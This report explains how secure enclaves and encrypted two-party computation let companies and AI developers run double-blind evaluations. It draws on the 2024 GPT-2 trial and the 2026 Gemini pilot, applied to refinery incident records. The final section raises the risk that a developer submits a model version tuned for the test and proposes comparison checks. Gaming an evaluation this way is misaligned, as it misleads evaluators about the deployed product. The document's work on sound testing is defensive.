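A hosted platform like MedBench shows its questions to the developer, while federated evaluation puts the developer's weights on the company's machines. A secure enclave avoids both kinds of exposure by running the evaluation in a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The company can send in its incident records and the developer its model, and neither sees what the other sent. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, argues that outside tests of proprietary AI need secrecy in both directions, and that current methods protect the evaluator particularly poorly.

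### How an enclave keeps a secret

Suppose a refinery sends a near-miss record to a server rented from a cloud company. Normally the cloud company could read anything in the server's memory. It could also run different software from what the refinery asked for and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave deals with both problems.

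The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also makes a temporary key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. It uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in main memory, so someone who inspected the memory directly would find only scrambled data.

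AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need protection too. According to Tinfoil (2026), which sells AI computing in enclaves, the hardware encrypts the main processor's memory, the traffic between that processor and the GPU and, on newer chips, the traffic between GPUs. Data in the GPU's own memory stays unencrypted, so the calculations run at almost full speed.

Encryption doesn't protect the records if the software inside the enclave copies them out, so the refinery has to know what software is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a digital fingerprint of the next layer's code. Any change to the code would change the fingerprint. The chip signs the set of fingerprints, and this signed report is called the attestation.

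The refinery's computer checks that the report's signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the fingerprints match the software it expects. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report includes a public key that the enclave made at startup, which the refinery uses to set up a channel that only that enclave can read. If any check fails, the refinery sends no data.

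A matching fingerprint proves that the enclave is running particular software, but not that the software is safe. To check that, someone has to read the source code, build the software from it and get exactly the same fingerprint (a "reproducible build"). The refinery can leave this to an expert it trusts. A single honest expert who gets a different fingerprint is enough to expose a substitution. Nobody outside the chip company can do this check for the lowest layers of software, because Intel and AMD keep that code private.

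The refinery therefore still relies on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not to conspire against it. Researchers have also demonstrated physical attacks on this kind of hardware, so it matters who can physically reach the server.

### The steps of a double-blind test

Attestation protects one customer from a cloud company. An AI test has two parties with secrets, and both need to agree on what the enclave will do. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, develops open-source software called PySyft that manages this. With a refinery and an AI developer, a test would go as follows:

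1. The two parties agree to the test, and one of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off, but has no other special power over it.
2. Each party checks the attestation for itself.
3. Each can upload a mock version of its secret. The refinery might supply an invented near miss in the same format as its real ones, and the developer a dummy model that accepts text and returns text. Each side uses the other's mock version to write and try out its code.
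4. Each uploads its real records or model, with the code needed to run the test.
5. Each reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result, such as a total score, only to whoever the parties agreed should have it.
7. The enclave shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

The fifth step is awkward for a developer whose code is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. The enclave then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data out. The refinery would not learn how the model works, but it would know that the hidden code could not send its records anywhere.

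### The 2024 trial

OpenMined first tried the method on AI with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used public stand-ins for the confidential model and data. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud with an Nvidia H100, the first GPU to support this kind of protection.

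A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions, and staff at both organisations approved it on a joint call. The session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the model and return the results, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The total presumably excludes the earlier work of setting up servers and changing firewall rules. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say only that the run took "under two hours".

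The trial would not have hidden everything even if the secrets had been real. According to Beers and Toner, Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code, though not its questions. The outside researcher could see the model's full architecture, which did no harm with GPT-2, but few developers would allow it with a commercial model. Because a leak would have harmed nobody, neither side's security staff had to decide whether to trust the enclave with something valuable.

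### The 2026 pilot

Google was the first developer to make that decision with a commercial model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model small enough to run on one H100. The technical paper by Trask, Messing and colleagues describes how the team set up the test.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran the first test. It used prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, covering subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. AVERI encrypted them before submitting them, then decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts, written to draw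 out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither AVERI nor the Singapore institute could see the model's weights, and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers. A refinery would want the same protection for its records and for the assistant's answers.

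The technical paper is good evidence that two organisations will trust an enclave with real secrets. But it gives neither a score nor the number of prompts the evaluators used, so nobody can use it to check whether Gemini scored the same inside the enclave as in ordinary use.

The team puts the slowdown from using an enclave at less than 5 percent, a figure they did not measure but took from a 2023 blog post by Nvidia, which makes the chips. Other measurements support the figure for language models. In *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found a slowdown of less than 5 percent for most typical queries, mainly from moving data between the main processor and the GPU. Most of them worked at Phala, which sells enclave services. In *TRUCE*, a study from Microsoft Research India, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of about 1 percent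 for a language model with 7 billion parameters and 18 percent for a far smaller one. Microsoft also rents out enclaves, but anyone can rent one and repeat the measurement. Even an 18 percent slowdown would hardly matter for a test of a few hundred incidents.

### What the evaluators had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues admit three weaknesses in the security of the 2026 pilot. They could not run Gemini using only open-source components, so some of its code stayed hidden and the enclave could not check all of it against an approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Because the answers went only to AVERI, the hidden code would still have needed another way to send data out of the enclave, but the evaluators could not rule that out by reading the code.

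The second weakness is in the operating system inside the enclave. Google publishes its source code and expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But the build requires Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical copy and compare its fingerprints with the published ones.

Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. This seems the most serious of the three, because Google already owned the model and ran the cloud. Google was the one party that the evaluators needed to keep from seeing the prompts, so the usual argument for trusting an enclave, that the cloud company has no reason to spy on its customer, did not apply. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, who also belongs to OpenMined, so the people vouching for the arrangement were not independent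 of the model's owner either.

Nothing suggests that Google looked at the data, but a refinery's lawyer would want someone other than Google to check the attestation. This is becoming easier, since by July 2026 Intel offered its own service for verifying attestations from Google's enclaves, according to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026). The 2024 trial had more independent checking, because Microsoft ran the cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestation, and neither had a stake in the result. Google may be less willing to put Gemini's weights on a competitor's cloud than Anthropic was to put GPT-2 on Microsoft's.

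The team found that legal agreements and code review had replaced computing power as the main obstacles. If twelve refineries negotiated separately with four developers, they would need 48 agreements. One standard contract, like the terms that hospitals sign for MedPerf, would need only sixteen signatures. Code review is harder to standardise because every developer's code is different and changes with each new version.

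### Computing on encrypted data

Secure two-party computation is a cryptographic method that also hides both the data and the model, but doesn't depend on trusting a chip. Each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking pieces. A refinery could split a gauge reading of 65 into 912 and −847, keep one piece and send the other to the developer, who learns nothing from it alone. The developer splits the model's weights in the same way. The two computers work on the pieces and combine them only to get the final answer. Each can add its pieces without contacting the other, but multiplying requires them to exchange messages, and an AI model does an enormous number of multiplications.

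In *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, Soin, Bhatu and colleagues (2021) tried this on 1,149 chest X-rays from seven sites in the United States and India. The model was as accurate as it was without encryption. But each image took 15 minutes instead of 0.3 seconds, and the two machines exchanged 60 gigabytes to process a 0.3-megabyte image. One pair of machines would have needed about twelve days for the whole set. The team countered that hospitals can spend months on legal agreements, and that many machines could work at once.

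The method has improved a lot since then. In 2024 Rajore and colleagues ran Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters compared with the X-ray model's 7 million. Each passage of 100 tokens (the word fragments that models read) took 12.3 seconds, still about 230 times slower than running the model normally.

Incident records are much longer than 100 tokens. At 20 tokens per alarm, the log of 3,712 alarms from the day of the Toledo fire would be about 74,000 tokens long. Even if processing time grew only in proportion to length, the 2024 system would need two and a half hours to process one such log and about a month to process 300. The strongest assistants run on models far larger than Llama 2. Both sides must also know the model's architecture, and the fastest versions rely on each side faithfully running the software it is given.

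TRUCE lets a developer and the owner of a private test choose among five arrangements. The table shows how each would apply to incident records and the time per passage that Rajore and colleagues measured with Llama 2.

| Who runs the test | Who else could see the records? | Who else could see the weights? | Seconds per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, as a hosted service | The developer | Nobody | Not measured |
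| The company, with a downloaded model | Nobody | Anyone, since they are public | Not measured |
| A trusted third party | The third party | The third party | 0.053 |
| An enclave | Nobody, if the hardware and software are sound | Nobody, on the same condition | 0.054 |
| Both sides, on encrypted data | Nobody | Nobody | 12.3 |

Using a third party is the simplest choice if both sides can find one they trust. Airlines already trust MITRE with their records, but developers are harder to persuade. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights just to keep a benchmark secret. A third party could instead host the enclave and run the test without being able to read the data or the model. This would also have avoided the awkward arrangement in which Google guarded the evaluators' prompts from itself.

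### Replacing the safety prompts with near misses

A refinery could follow the steps of the 2026 pilot, using its own near misses in place of AVERI's prompts. Once the enclave shut down, the developer would have no copy of the records for a litigant to demand, a benefit AVERI had little need for. The refinery would still have its own copy, and nobody has asked a court whether sending an encrypted investigation report into an enclave affects the report's legal protection.

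A leak would also do more harm than spoiling one test item, as a leaked safety prompt does, because a near-miss report could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. AVERI's decision to accept code it could not inspect is therefore a poor guide to what a refinery would accept.

The closest parallel so far is the version of MedPerf that runs in enclaves. It handles hospitals' private brain scans and gives cryptographic proof that approved code is running on the right hardware before any patient data becomes available, according to IT Brief New Zealand. But scoring an assistant's advice about a refinery takes more judgement than scoring a tumour outline, which a program can do automatically. The advice also depends on longer records and often on other software.

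#### Long records and large models

Neither pilot used anything like a full alarm log. The length probably won't slow an enclave much, because most of the slowdown comes from moving data between the processor and the GPU, and even the Toledo log's 74,000 tokens make a tiny file. In a newer test, Nvidia ran a model with 397 billion parameters on its Blackwell Ultra chips and found minimal slowdown with inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. That is about a ninth of the length of the Toledo log, so somebody should measure the slowdown with real logs.

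Large models are a bigger difficulty. Both pilots used models that fit on one GPU, but the strongest models need several, and the links between GPUs are encrypted only from the Blackwell generation onwards. The 2024 team also warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model, which is mainly a concern for the developer.

#### Tools

Many assistants search manuals, run calculations or look things up on the web. An enclave protects a refinery's record partly by preventing the software inside from sending messages out, and a web search based on the record would reveal part of it. The developer would therefore have to put the search index, the manuals and every other tool inside the enclave. The refinery would then have much more code to review, and a rule that permits only mathematical functions would not allow a search tool.

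If the assistant relies on live web searches, the evaluator has to turn them off, and the score then measures a weaker product than the one on sale. The evaluator could estimate the difference by running the assistant on public incidents with and without web access. Neither pilot included any tools.

#### Graders

MLCommons normally uses a set of AI models to grade AILuminate answers, according to its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. In the pilot, AVERI's staff could read the answers instead because AVERI already had the prompts. If the test used incident records, an evaluator who read the answers would learn much of what the refinery wanted to hide.

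The refinery's own engineers could decrypt and grade the answers, though graders at different companies may not be equally strict. Alternatively, an AI judge in the enclave could grade them, with only the scores released. The judge would take up GPU memory and add more code to approve, and engineers would still need to check a sample of its grades. An enclave does not prevent differencing either, so the parties would have to limit how many scores they release.

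#### A third party to the test

The pilots involved two parties, but an independent test of an incident assistant involves at least three: the company with the records, the developer and the evaluator. In principle, the same steps work with three. The company would upload the test items, the developer the assistant, and the evaluator the scoring code, and all three would approve the run. The evaluator could write its code using the company's invented near miss, without seeing a real one.

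The evaluator would then score questions it had never read, so someone has to check their quality. Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor inspect a random sample. If more than 5 percent of a large set of items were faulty, the chance that 100 random items would all be sound is less than 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent. The company would first give the auditor a digital fingerprint of every item, and the enclave would check that the test items matched those the auditor had sampled. This reveals 100 incidents to the auditor, which is more than many companies have. A small company might prefer to let the auditor read ten, but if 5 percent of the items were faulty, a sample of ten would include a faulty one only about 40 percent of the time.

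#### Is it the same assistant?

The developer also has to upload the same product it sells. An enclave can prove which files it ran, but the assistant that operators use runs somewhere else, so the developer could submit a version tuned for the test. Beers and Toner mention checks against swapping models as something future systems could include.

The evaluator can already check roughly whether the model in the enclave is the same as the one in the public service, by asking both a few hundred harmless questions and comparing how often each answers correctly. Two copies of the same model might give slightly different answers, but their scores should be close. A large gap would be a reason to ask the developer for an explanation before publishing anything.
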